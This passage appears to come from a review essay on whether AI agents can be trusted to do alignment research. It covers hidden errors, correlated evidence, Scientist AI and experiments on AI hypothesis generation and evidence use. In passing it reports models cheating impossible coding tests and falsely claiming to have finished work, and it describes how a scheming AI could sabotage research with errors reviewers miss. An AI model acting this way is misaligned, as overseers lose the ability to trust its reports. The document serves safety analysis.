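Both predictions follow from the hypothesis, so a reviewer who checks the derivation line by line will pass both. To catch the weak test, the reviewer has to ask what the researchers would expect to see if the hypothesis were false. Weak tests are easier to catch than missing hypotheses because this question can be answered, but the answer depends on which rival hypotheses someone has thought of. A reviewer who doesn't consider that rewriting might change how harmful a request looks will put the second probability near 0.1 and mistake the weak test for a strong one. The plain steering experiments on evaluation awareness had this weakness until Feng and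 colleagues separated awareness from refusal.

Duhem saw a related limit in even the best experiments. The particle theory of the time predicted that light would travel faster in water than in air, and the wave theory predicted the reverse. Léon Foucault tested these predictions and found that light was slower in water. Duhem denied that this proved the wave theory, since light might be neither a stream of particles nor a wave in a medium.

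### Why an AI's errors may be harder to spot

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving, all at AISI, make the most detailed case that automated research could go wrong unnoticed when someone weighs the evidence. They examine a plan in which AI agents do the safety research on the agents that will replace them. Each round ends with an overall safety assessment, which uses all the available research to give a calibrated estimate of how likely the new agent is to be unsafe. If the risk looks low enough, the laboratory deploys the new agent, which then helps to assess its own successor. Bowkis and colleagues set sabotage aside by assuming that the first agent is not scheming. They argue that the plan could still lead a laboratory to deploy a dangerous model while sincerely believing it was safe.

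Their argument contrasts fuzzy tasks with crisp ones, where experts reliably agree on what counts as success. Deciding whether a photograph contains a bus is fuzzy, but people do it well and can supervise a machine that does it. The trouble comes from fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is also systematically flawed. One is deciding what a measurement implies about safety. Researchers can't give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm and see what happens, so they measure something else, such as performance on an honesty test, and judge how far the result carries over. Another is combining results whose errors may be correlated. They also mention steering a body of research, which means choosing the directions worth pursuing and judging whether the work covers enough ground. That belongs to hypothesis generation, so their argument applies to more than the last stage.

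Crisp tasks also contain fuzzy ones. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour, for example, has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to read an ambiguous transcript. These small choices affect how informative its final number is.

Human science is full of such judgements and has made progress anyway. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether. Physicists abandoned this idea because of Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Bowkis and colleagues accept that later work often corrects errors of judgement, but they doubt that alignment research can rely on this, because the correction may come only after a laboratory has deployed the model. This worry applies more to the final assessment than to single experiments, which a laboratory can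 repeat as often as it likes before deployment.

They give five reasons to expect that people will find errors in AI research harder to spot than errors in human research. The most general is optimisation pressure. Developers train models on human approval, which removes the errors that people notice and leaves the others. In a made-up example, an AI makes 100 errors, 80 conspicuous and 20 subtle. Reviewers catch 90 per cent of the conspicuous errors and 10 per cent of the subtle ones, or 74 in all. Training then removes errors in the same proportions, leaving 8 conspicuous and 18 subtle. The work has improved, but reviewers now catch only 9 of the remaining 26 errors, or about 35 per cent. A laboratory that still relied on its old detection rate of 74 per cent would expect about 7 errors to get past its reviewers, when 17 would.

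AI systems also make mistakes unlike human ones, which people don't think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file whose name reveals its purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer who knows this example can easily check file names, but models can pick up much subtler clues about where a text came from. The volume of AI output also leaves reviewers less time for each result and makes connections between results harder to see. Copies of one model share their weights and training data, so their errors are more closely correlated than those of separate human researchers. Finally, the safety of very capable systems may eventually depend on arguments that no person can follow.

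These are reasons to expect a low detection rate, but the evidence that Bowkis and colleagues cite is mostly about how often AI systems err. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, tried to cheat the tests in 45 per cent of a set of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such work in 29 per cent of samples. People caught these cases, and Bowkis and colleagues say that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. They expect this to change as agents take on work that is harder to verify, especially once agents invent the measures of success that later research relies on. A flaw in such a measure would affect every study that used it.

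A system trying to sabotage research would deliberately choose errors that reviewers are unlikely to notice. It could leave out a promising hypothesis, propose a test that a false hypothesis would pass, or cite many agreeing studies without mentioning what they have in common. Its reports may look similar to those of an honest system that makes the same kinds of errors under pressure to please reviewers.

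### Ten studies that share an assumption

Bowkis and colleagues illustrate the problem of correlated evidence with ten papers, each of which supports the safety of a new agent and all of which rely on the same theory of what drives an agent's behaviour. Numbers make it clear how much this matters. Let ten studies each put a model through a different safety test, which a safe model passes with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.3. The model passes all ten. Each pass is three times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one, so if the studies are independent, together they favour safety by

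(0.9 / 0.3)¹⁰ = 3¹⁰ = 59,049 to 1.

Now let all ten studies assume that the model can't tell it is being tested. There is a 10 per cent chance that this assumption is false, and if it is, an unsafe model will behave well and pass each test with probability 0.9, just as a safe one would. The ratio becomes

0.9¹⁰ / (0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 10 to 1.

The chance that an unsafe model passes all ten tests by luck is about five in a million. The chance that it passes them because the assumption is false is about 3.5 in 100, so luck hardly affects the answer. The next table shows how the evidence grows as the model passes more tests.

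| Studies passed | Ratio if the assumption is certainly true | Ratio if it has a 10% chance of being false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| 5 | 243 to 1 | 9.6 to 1 |
| 10 | 59,049 to 1 | 10 to 1 |

Because the shared assumption may be false, the last five studies add almost nothing, and a thousand more would not raise the ratio above 10 to 1. The ratio cannot exceed one divided by the chance that the assumption is false. A laboratory that put that chance at 1 per cent would get about 100 to 1, and one that put it at 30 per cent would get about 3 to 1. The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on the estimate of that chance, which is not in any of the ten studies.

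A reviewer could check all ten papers and miss the mistake, because it was made in multiplying their results together and each paper is correct on its own. Once someone has identified the assumption, the remedies are fairly clear. Research that cut the chance of its being false from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would be worth more than any number of further tests of the same kind. The laboratory could also vary its methods. If five of the studies relied on one assumption and five on another, each with its own separate 10 per cent chance of being false, the ratio would be about 93 to 1.

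Finding the assumption is the hard part. Bowkis and colleagues trace correlations between studies to the agents, to biases that human reviewers share and to the common methods of a field. Comparing studies two at a time will not always reveal these correlations. For example, when two fair coins are tossed, the result of the first, the result of the second and whether they match are independent in pairs, yet any two of these facts determine the third. Correlations can also appear suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every study that had ruled this out would become unreliable at once. An agent could simplify the calculation by selecting the few studies that matter most, but the laboratory would then have to trust its selection. Engineers who write safety cases sometimes draw the dependencies as a network of linked probabilities, which accounts only for the correlations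 people have noticed.

### How much evidence is enough

Whether 10 to 1 is good enough depends on what happens if the conclusion is wrong. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, compared the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. No amount of evidence makes either certain, so somebody has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and a sensible person would demand stronger evidence for the claim about the drug. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

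The ten studies show how this affects a decision. Suppose the laboratory thought beforehand that the model was 80 per cent likely to be safe, which is odds of 4 to 1. Treating the studies as independent raises the odds to 236,196 to 1, while allowing for the shared assumption raises them to only 40 to 1, a chance of about 2.4 per cent that the model is unsafe. To keep its expected loss as low as possible, the laboratory should release the model only if

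odds that the model is safe > cost of releasing an unsafe model / cost of holding back a safe one.

If releasing an unsafe model is 20 times as bad as holding back a safe one, both calculations favor release, so the mistake about independence makes no difference. If it is 1,000 times as bad, only the faulty calculation favors release. The same error in weighing evidence can therefore be harmless in ordinary research but disastrous in a safety assessment.

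These judgements would remain in science even if researchers, or an AI, reported only a probability and left the people responsible for the decision to weigh the consequences. Douglas argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that researchers take inductive risks long before they reach a conclusion, when they choose a method, decide whether doubtful data are sound and interpret what they find. The decision-makers never see most of these choices. Rudner's argument is weaker. He held that reporting a probability of *p* means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is *p*, which requires the same kind of judgement. This seems too quick, because a report can include its own uncertainty and leave the reader to act on it.

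Douglas uses the example of the significance threshold in studies of whether dioxins cause cancer in laboratory animals. A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more real harms. Reducing both errors at once takes more animals or a better method. Researchers usually take the threshold from the custom of their field or the default in their software, though Rudner quoted a statistics textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the usual levels.

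An AI that weighs evidence makes many such choices, and may make them differently from the people who rely on it. A 5 per cent threshold that suits a search for promising ideas, where a false positive leads to one more experiment, could be quite wrong for a test meant to detect a dangerous model, because a strict threshold for raising the alarm makes dangerous models easier to miss. A reviewer can catch the mistake if the AI reports the threshold and its reason for choosing it.

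### Splitting the judgement into parts

One response is to break a judgement that people make badly into smaller judgements that they can make well. In debate, a method that Irving and two colleagues proposed in 2018, one AI defends a claim and another attacks it before a human judge. If the claim rests on ten parts, each part on ten smaller ones, and each of those on ten details, there are 1,000 details in all. The attacker picks the part it thinks is false, then a smaller part within it, then one detail, and the judge has to rule only on that detail.

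This works for a deductive argument, where a false conclusion reached by valid steps must rest on at least one false premise. Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving, doubt that it works for an overall safety assessment. Some of the details will still be matters of judgement, such as how much an experiment on a specially built model reveals about a real one. Splitting the question still helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that holds in alignment research. And when the pieces are correlated probabilities, every piece can be right while the total is wrong, so an attacker who checked the ten studies one by one would find no error in any of them.

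A good attacker would instead point to the assumption the studies share. The judge could then confirm by reading that all ten studies make it, which is easier than thinking of it unaided. But the judge would still have to estimate how likely the assumption is to be false, and the verdict depends on that estimate. Two debaters with the same training might also both overlook the assumption.

Another suggestion is to have one agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can read properly. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the condensed version, and the condensed version would be scored on how well those predictions matched. This would make review easier, but it rewards faithfulness to the original research, so if all the original studies shared a false assumption, a perfect condensation would share it too.

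### Training on easier tasks

*Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* (Joshua Clymer, 2025) proposes training AI systems on research that people can grade and relying on them to carry the same habits over to research that people can't. Graders score how an agent changes its mind in response to evidence and whether it identifies the important uncertainties. They use questions on which they have no strong views, such as how student loan policy affects university enrolment, so that they don't just reward agreement. The developers train several agents under slightly different conditions and put the important questions to all of them. To check that the training worked, the developers could exclude everything published after 2020 from the training data and see whether the agents discover the main results for themselves.

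The method is attractive because graders can recognize good reasoning without knowing the right answer. Clymer accepts that it fails if the agents are egregiously misaligned, for instance if they seek human approval, because they would reason well only while somebody could tell the difference. One critic in the discussion added that an AI might be able to tell original research from work that people know how to grade, unless its developers severely restrict what it knows. Another found that language models' mistakes in mathematics looked so convincing that finding and fixing them took longer than doing the work alone.

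Bowkis and colleagues raise a difficulty that applies even to well-meaning agents. Training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests might teach it what makes models honest, or only what those tests report, including their flaws. Someone would have to grade the model on the hard task to find out which, but the approach is meant for tasks that nobody can grade. The held-out results from after 2020 partly address this by showing whether an agent would have made discoveries that were new at the time. But people have since been able to confirm those discoveries, so success with them is weaker evidence about questions that will stay unconfirmed.

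The errors of a group of advisers may also be correlated. Clymer's companion essay, *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?*, describes a diverse population of AI agents that go wrong in slightly different ways and so notice one another's failures. This helps less if the agents are similar. Ten agents with the same base model and the same graders could agree for the same bad reason, and their agreement would then be little stronger evidence than one agent's opinion.

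### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, would hand over more of the reasoning, but to a different kind of AI system. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that has no goals in the world. One component generates theories that explain the data, and another uses those theories to estimate the probability of any answer to any question. People would still carry out the experiments.

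The design follows Bayes' rule. The system weighs each theory *T* by how well it predicts the data *D* and by how briefly it can be stated:

P(*T* | *D*) ∝ P(*D* | *T*) × 2^(−length of *T* in bits).

A theory that needs ten extra bits therefore starts with 1,024 times less weight. To answer a question, the system averages over all theories that remain plausible. If two theories fit equally well, and one gives an action an 80 per cent chance of causing harm while the other gives it none, the system reports 40 per cent. A system trained in the ordinary way might settle on either theory and report that theory's answer with full confidence.

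The same probabilities can guide the choice of experiments. The system would favour those with the highest expected information gain, the amount by which the result should reduce uncertainty about which theory is true. The weak test of evaluation awareness described earlier would yield about 0.014 bits and the strong one about 0.53, so the system would reject the weak test, even though it would pass a line-by-line check of the derivation. The system would also handle the ten studies correctly, as long as it assigned a probability to the shared assumption. If none of its theories allowed for the assumption to be false, it would report the same 59,049 to 1 as anyone else. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers have so far tried these methods only on short theories in particular fields, and still have to show that they work at a larger scale.

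In a later paper the aim is to show that such a system would be unlikely to deceive. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, would have it learn from records of the form "this author claimed X", and treat the truth of X as a separate question, so that it explains what people say and does not imitate them. Its training would never reward a prediction for its effects on the world. To cause a serious disaster, the predictor would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions, and very few of the possible predictors do that. The main theorem states that

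P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*,

where *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that fit the training objective equally well before training favours any of them, and *C* is the most by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million. These figures are only an illustration. The paper argues that both quantities should be small, and it states what the system must do to sort claims from facts without yet supplying a complete algorithm for doing it.

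The theorem is about hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude mistakes that come from too little data or computing power, and they define safety relative to what the available evidence supports, which may differ from the truth. If the plan worked, it would remove much of the reason to fear sabotage at every stage. But the predictor could still be wrong even without hidden goals, and its mistakes would recur wherever the laboratory used it. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore recommends Scientist AI as one part of a larger system that includes independent verification and operational controls.

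## Experiments on proposing hypotheses and predicting results

Testing a hypothesis takes time, so laboratories usually have to choose among proposals by reading them. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) measured how well experts' opinions of a proposal predict their opinions of it after someone has carried it out.

### The same ideas before and after testing

In an earlier study, human experts and an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed new ways of prompting language models, for purposes such as reducing bias or improving factual accuracy. Expert reviewers rated the AI's ideas higher. For the new study, Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers and gave each a random idea from the topics they preferred, without revealing whether a person or an AI had written it. Of the 43 ideas, 19 came from experts and 24 from the AI. The researchers spent an average of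 103 hours implementing their idea, running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset but not the method. Another 58 experts reviewed the projects, again without knowing who had proposed the ideas.

The table gives the average scores, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Measure | Expert ideas: before | After | Change | AI ideas: before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
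| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the expert ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas went from ahead to behind on every measure, although with only 43 projects the final differences could be due to chance. So the study shows that the AI's lead disappeared once people tried the ideas out, but it doesn't establish that the experts had better ideas.

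Reviewers of the untested proposals had to guess whether each idea would work, and they often assumed it would. One admitted that the outcome for an AI idea was "pretty hard to predict". Reviewers of the finished projects could see the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons with earlier methods and high computing costs, which the first reviewers had almost entirely overlooked. The expert ideas went through the same scrutiny and mostly kept their scores, so stricter reviewing can't fully explain why the AI ideas' scores fell. Si and colleagues also checked whether the researchers had weakened the AI ideas while carrying them out. In six AI projects, the researchers had used automatic scoring instead of a costly study with human raters, but excluding these projects did not change the conclusion.

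For most measures, an idea's score before testing was only weakly correlated with its score afterwards. For the AI ideas, the correlation on excitement was moderately negative, so a laboratory that funded the AI proposals rated most exciting might have done worse than one that chose at random. The first laboratory would have spent about 94 hours on each project, the average for the AI ideas, before the failure became fairly clear.

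Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and AI agents have since proposed alignment methods that beat human ideas. Ideas about prompting are also unusually quick to test. The finding about reviewers should stay true for longer than the finding about the model, because the way people read proposals has changed little.

A smaller test gave a similar result. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) used 26 pairs of ideas, each made up of a version that had been carried out and an untested rewrite. A judge who saw only the text rated the rewrite higher in ten pairs, compared with about 13 expected by chance. Access to related literature did not prevent this. Some of the untested rewrites may have been better ideas.

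Using AI systems as reviewers doesn't solve the problem. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 6,749 scientists rate AI hypotheses based on the scientists' own recent preprints. When AI judges rated the same hypotheses, the correlation between their scores and the scientists' was never above 0.35 on any measure. Bao and colleagues then trained a model on the scientists' ratings. Given two hypotheses from biology or social science, it picked the one the scientist had rated higher 62 to 69 per cent of the time, depending on the field and the measure. But the model learned to predict experts' opinions of untested ideas, and in the execution study those opinions were a poor guide to how the ideas turned out.

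### Inferring a mechanism from data

A proposed hypothesis can be scored without relying on anyone's opinion if the right answer is already known. Xie, Long and colleagues (2026), in *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*, built 300 tasks this way. They wrote equations for mechanisms from published papers in 14 fields, such as molecules gradually blocking a catalyst's active sites. They then used the equations to generate results for the conditions recorded in an unrelated real dataset. An AI agent saw part of the data and had to explain in words what was producing the results.

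A separate language model, which did not see the data, used the explanation to predict whether a measurement should rise, fall or stay the same when one condition changed. Xie and colleagues scored the explanation by the share of these predictions that matched what the true mechanism implied. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, scored about 65 per cent on easy tasks and 50 per cent on hard ones, where simple trends in the data are misleading. An explanation written for a different task scored about 40 per cent. The other general-purpose agents scored lower than this on the hard tasks, partly because Xie and colleagues treated a missing answer as an empty explanation.

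In a follow-up on 40 tasks, Xie and colleagues gave two of the agents a summary of how the results varied across conditions. They computed the summary from data the agents already had, so it contained no new observations. Both agents' scores rose by 10 percentage points. When the agents instead had to keep careful records of their own findings, their scores rose by only about 2 points. So part of the difficulty was that the agents had overlooked patterns in their data, which they couldn't recover by keeping better records of what they had noticed.

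A reviewer who reads only the final hypothesis could miss this omission. It is easier to fix than most errors, because the reviewer can compute the same kind of summary and check whether the hypothesis explains it. But even with the summaries, the agents did worse than a correct description of the mechanism would have, so they also had trouble turning patterns into an explanation.

### The range of ideas

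If an AI keeps proposing the same kind of hypothesis, each one may look reasonable while the list leaves out most of the possibilities. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) looked for this problem in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, starting from 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. For each paper, they identified four to eight earlier works that seemed to have led to it and asked nine language models to propose a new idea from the titles and abstracts of those works. They sorted the ideas by the research gap each was meant to fill and the method it used.

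The models' ideas combined existing work much more often than the human ideas did. Connecting separate lines of work motivated 12.1 per cent of the human ideas and 47.1 to 64.2 per cent of the models' ideas, depending on the model. Synthesis was the main method in 5.1 per cent of the human ideas and 22.5 to 38.7 per cent of the models'. In a closer analysis of two models, "replace" described the central step in about 9 per cent of human ideas and 1 per cent of the models'. Giving models summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts did not bring their ideas closer to the human pattern.

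Some of this gap may come from how the comparison was set up. The human ideas came from thousands of research teams and had survived to publication, while each model was a single source. Li and Chen point out that the idea in a published paper is rarely the one the project started with, so researchers may also begin by combining things and change course when the results come in.

When the two models worked from the same literature, their proposals also tended to be more similar to each other than either was to the human idea. A laboratory that compared two models' lists to estimate how many hypotheses were missing would therefore tend to underestimate the number.

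Studies conflict on whether reasoning before answering widens the range of hypotheses a model proposes. Bao and colleagues found that models designed to reason first covered a wider range than ordinary chat models. Chen and colleagues switched the thinking mode on and off in two models and found that thinking narrowed the range. In one of them, Qwen3-8B, thinking raised the share of ideas about connecting separate work from 49.7 to 71.1 per cent. The results may conflict because Bao and colleagues measured how far apart the hypotheses were in meaning, while Chen and colleagues counted types of idea. Ten proposals to combine two methods, each on a different subject, could count as varied on the first measure but uniform on the second. Chen and colleagues isolated the effect of thinking better, because they compared each model with and without it, but they tested only two models.

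Bao and colleagues also counted null hypotheses, which state that something has no effect or that two things are unrelated. Scientists seldom proposed these, and all 26 models proposed them even less often. The researchers suggest that this is because journals publish few null results, so models see few of them in training. The study included no failed experiments, so it didn't test whether models are reluctant to give up a hypothesis when a test fails.

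A missing null hypothesis is also easier to supply than most missing hypotheses, because a reviewer can write one by negating the AI's hypothesis. If the AI suggests that recognising a test makes a model refuse more requests, the null is that it makes no difference. Someone still has to choose to investigate the null. Scientists' preferences may not widen the range of hypotheses considered, because in the same survey they were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own.

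### Forecasting a result

Forecasting an experiment's result is different from deriving the result a hypothesis implies. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) gives the example of Mendeleev, who used his periodic table to predict the density and atomic weight of gallium years before anyone isolated the element. His forecast was good only because the table was right, since a faultless derivation from a wrong table would have given a false forecast.

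In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested forecasting as part of a study of whether auditors can detect sabotage. One of the study's ten projects tested whether telling a model to adopt another model's identity changes its behaviour. Before six of the experiments, three or four researchers and ten AI models forecast the answers to the main questions. With questions weighted by importance, the researchers' forecasts were fully correct on 39.8 per cent of points, partly correct on 27.6 per cent and wrong on 32.6 per cent. The AI models were fully correct on 34 to 47 per cent. With half marks for partly correct answers, the researchers scored 53.6 per cent and the models between 48.0 and 61.2 per cent. Six experiments are too few to say which group forecasts better, but neither was reliable.

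This matters for checking because a surprising result seems a natural place to look for a mistake. Suppose that 10 of 100 results are wrong and, generously, that every wrong result contradicts the reviewer's forecast. If the reviewer's forecasts are as poor as these researchers' were, about a third of the 90 correct results will contradict them too:

90 × 0.326 ≈ 29.

The reviewer then has 39 surprising results, of which only 10, about a quarter, are mistakes. If the reviewer's forecasts were wrong only 5 per cent of the time, the correct results would produce about 4.5 surprises, and nearly 70 per cent of the surprises would be mistakes. Surprise is therefore a weak sign of error in a field where correct results are often surprising. In practice it is weaker still, because some wrong results will match the forecast and attract no attention. Shenoy and colleagues note that uncertainty about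 what a result should be can also hamper a saboteur, who may need to know the true result to decide which way to change it.

Surprise may be more informative when an expert has said beforehand that the outcome is predictable. In *SciPredict* (2026), a test of forecasting in the natural sciences, experts were right 80 per cent of the time on the questions they considered most predictable and 5 per cent of the time on those they considered least predictable. The AI models were much worse at telling predictable from unpredictable questions. If forecasts were right 80 per cent of the time, the example above would have 18 false alarms instead of 29, and about 36 per cent of surprising results would be mistakes. That is an improvement, but most surprising results would still be correct.

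Other fields may be more predictable. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) cites a paper in *Nature* by Ashokkumar and colleagues reporting that language models can predict the results of social science experiments. *TasteVal* (2026) points out that a researcher who can predict an outcome accurately doesn't need to run the experiment. But at the accuracy Shenoy and colleagues found, skipping experiments would be risky in AI safety research, because a laboratory that relied on a wrong forecast would never see the result that could have corrected it.

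### Deriving what a hypothesis implies

AI models are much better at deriving consequences, at least when a problem states everything they need. In *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 39 models on 75 problems they wrote in quantum field theory, the mathematical framework for describing particles and forces. Each problem has a definite formula as its answer. Twelve models solved more than 95 per cent of the problems, and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all of them.

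Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PHYRD*, made the task harder by changing the theory. They gave models 63 problems that require deriving published results and 43 that require working out what follows when one of the original conditions is changed. In one of the altered problems, four roots of an equation, which would normally merge in separate pairs, all merge at a single point. The formula for an isolated pair no longer applies, so the model has to detect this and derive a new one. Without tools, the five models completely solved between 18.6 and 74.4 per cent of the altered problems. With algebra software and access to literature, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 79.1 per cent.

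On the published results, the models answered 80 to 88 per cent of the parts of a problem correctly on average but completed only 49 to 68 per cent of the problems. Of the 133 incomplete solutions, 78 were missing just one part. Even one missing part matters when a laboratory is about to spend money testing the prediction, because a single wrong condition can make the whole test uninformative.

Zhang and colleagues also counted the types of error in 209 pairs of answers to the altered problems. Each pair had one answer given without tools and one given with them.

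| Type of error | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 123 | 67 |
| Conceptual | 70 | 75 |
| Incomplete or unsupported | 74 | 50 |
| Derivation | 28 | 16 |
| Total | 295 | 208 |

With tools, the models made far fewer calculation errors but about as many conceptual errors, such as applying a formula outside the conditions where it holds. The two settings also differed in how much reasoning the models could do, so the tools may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the pattern fits Duhem's point that a prediction depends on auxiliary assumptions. Someone still has to check whether a formula applies, even when software has confirmed the algebra.

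*Grading the Unspoken* (2026) found a similar weakness with twelve questions on quantum field theory and string theory. Models did nearly perfectly on explicit derivations but failed when they had to supply a conceptual step the question didn't state. Changing the prompts suggested that the models had the necessary knowledge but chose the wrong way to represent the problem. Twelve questions are very few, but they test the kind of step that a researcher would have to state when using a proof checker.

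A right answer can also come with a derivation that doesn't support it. Liu and colleagues used an AI judge to check for this, and it flagged an average of 7.2 per cent of correct answers across all 39 models, though the strongest models rarely had this problem. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to derive a quantity called the central charge, which in this problem depends on a parameter λ. Its working implied that the central charge was always 2. It then mentioned "careful sign tracking" and gave the correct formula without deriving it, perhaps because the result was in its training data.

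A reader who has the answer key to a textbook problem might not care whether the derivation is sound, but the derivation is the only reason to believe a new prediction before the experiment. A reviewer who simplified the faulty line in the Opus example would find the contradiction without knowing the correct answer.

### Which stage is easier to check

Predictions are easier to check than proposed hypotheses, provided that the hypothesis behind them and its assumptions are written down. A reviewer can find the faulty line in a derivation before anyone runs an experiment. Reading a hypothesis reveals much less about whether it is any good. Testing it can reveal a great deal, but this takes perhaps a hundred hours of work, and nobody can test a hypothesis that was never proposed.

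Xie and colleagues used the same language model and the same questions to score the true mechanisms and the agents' guesses, which allows a rough comparison of how often AI systems err at each stage. Given the true mechanism with its equations, the language model worked out about 97 per cent of the consequences correctly. When it had only a description in words, it got 88 per cent right on easy tasks and 83 per cent on hard ones. With the best agent's hypotheses, it got only about 65 per cent right on easy tasks and 50 per cent on hard ones. Finding the mechanism was clearly harder than drawing conclusions from it. The lower scores for descriptions in words are also a reason to ask for hypotheses in as exact a form as the subject allows, since a vague one may not determine what should happen.

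These error rates don't show how many of the errors a person would find unaided. Zhang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues graded the physics answers against reference solutions, which reviewers of new research won't have. Si and colleagues measured human judgement of hypotheses, but only for ideas one person could test within three months. Some hypotheses in alignment research concern systems that don't exist yet, and a poor initial judgement of those might go uncorrected for years. None of these studies of ideas and derivations included an AI that was trying to mislead its reviewers.

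The physics problems also leave out an important part of deriving predictions, which is choosing a test that would distinguish a hypothesis from its rivals, because they specify what to derive. A model could solve all of them and still propose a test as weak as the evaluation awareness test that would probably succeed even if the hypothesis were false.

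## Experiments on whether AI systems follow the evidence

Researchers should adjust their confidence in a hypothesis based on experimental results. An AI agent can give the right answer without using the results, if it already knew the answer or could rule out the alternatives. Nobody would notice this on a question with a familiar answer. But the same agent could go wrong when the familiar answer is false, and researchers run experiments largely to find such cases.

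### Labelling the steps of an agent's reasoning

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran AI agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific domains. Some tasks, such as setting up a molecular simulation, follow a known procedure. In others, the agent has to work out something hidden, such as the structure of an unknown molecule or the ions dissolved in a sample.

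To study how the agents reasoned, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, label the steps in 626 transcripts as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments to an answer. The model also linked steps, for instance a piece of evidence to the judgement it informed. Evidence with no link to a later step counted as ignored.

The agent ignored evidence it had gathered in 68 per cent of the transcripts and never updated its beliefs in 71 per cent. Contrary evidence led it to revise a hypothesis in only 26 per cent. Agents rarely tested one hypothesis in several independent ways (7 per cent).

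Two transcripts show what these labels mean. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 retrieved a list of 20 candidate structures while trying to identify a molecule. The list included the correct structure, but the agent guessed structures one at a time without using the list to narrow the options. In the other, it proposed an isopropyl ester and simulated its spectrum. The simulated spectrum had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the experimental spectrum had a signal from three. The agent wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", then submitted the isopropyl ester anyway, reasoning that simulations can be wrong. A reviewer who reads the whole transcript can catch both mistakes, but the list might be left out of a short report.

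The percentages are less informative than the cases. They also differ a great deal between models.

| Share of transcripts in which the agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ignored some evidence | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| never revised a hypothesis | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed best on the tasks and revised its hypotheses most often, yet it also ignored evidence most often. The likely reason is that it used its tools more and so gathered more evidence, and one unused result is enough for a transcript to count. An agent that uses each result 90 per cent of the time will leave at least one unused in

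1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 per cent

of runs with ten results, but in only 34 per cent of runs with four. The headline figure of 68 per cent therefore doesn't mean that agents ignored two thirds of their evidence. Similarly, an agent has no reason to revise a hypothesis that was right from the start.

The labels are also open to doubt because one of the three models under study produced them. Experts who reviewed 25 transcripts agreed with 95.7 per cent of its labels and links, though slightly less often with the links. Each link the model missed makes a piece of evidence look ignored. Newer models have since overtaken all three, so the rates apply to an older generation of models.

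Another result suggests that the problem was more than carelessness. Ríos-García and colleagues gave agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run. One or two steps improved their results on procedural tasks, but on tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses, the agents improved only when given nearly the whole solution.

### Editing the data

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested newer models, and instead of interpreting what the agents wrote, they changed the evidence and watched whether the answers changed. They used 18 multiple-choice questions about single-cell data, which record how active each gene is in each individual cell. For each question they chose in advance a statistic that determines which answer the data support. They then made three edited versions of the data files:

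- **Preserved:** they shuffled the order of cells and genes and renamed the samples, which leaves the evidence intact.
- **Withdrawn:** they removed the evidence for the correct answer.
- **Reversed:** they altered the data to support a different option.

Zhang and Li recomputed the statistic on every file to confirm that each edit had worked, and ran the same agent with the same prompt on every version. During development, one agent discovered a swap from an old file name left inside a compressed file, so they rewrote all the files, including the originals, in one standard format to hide the edits.

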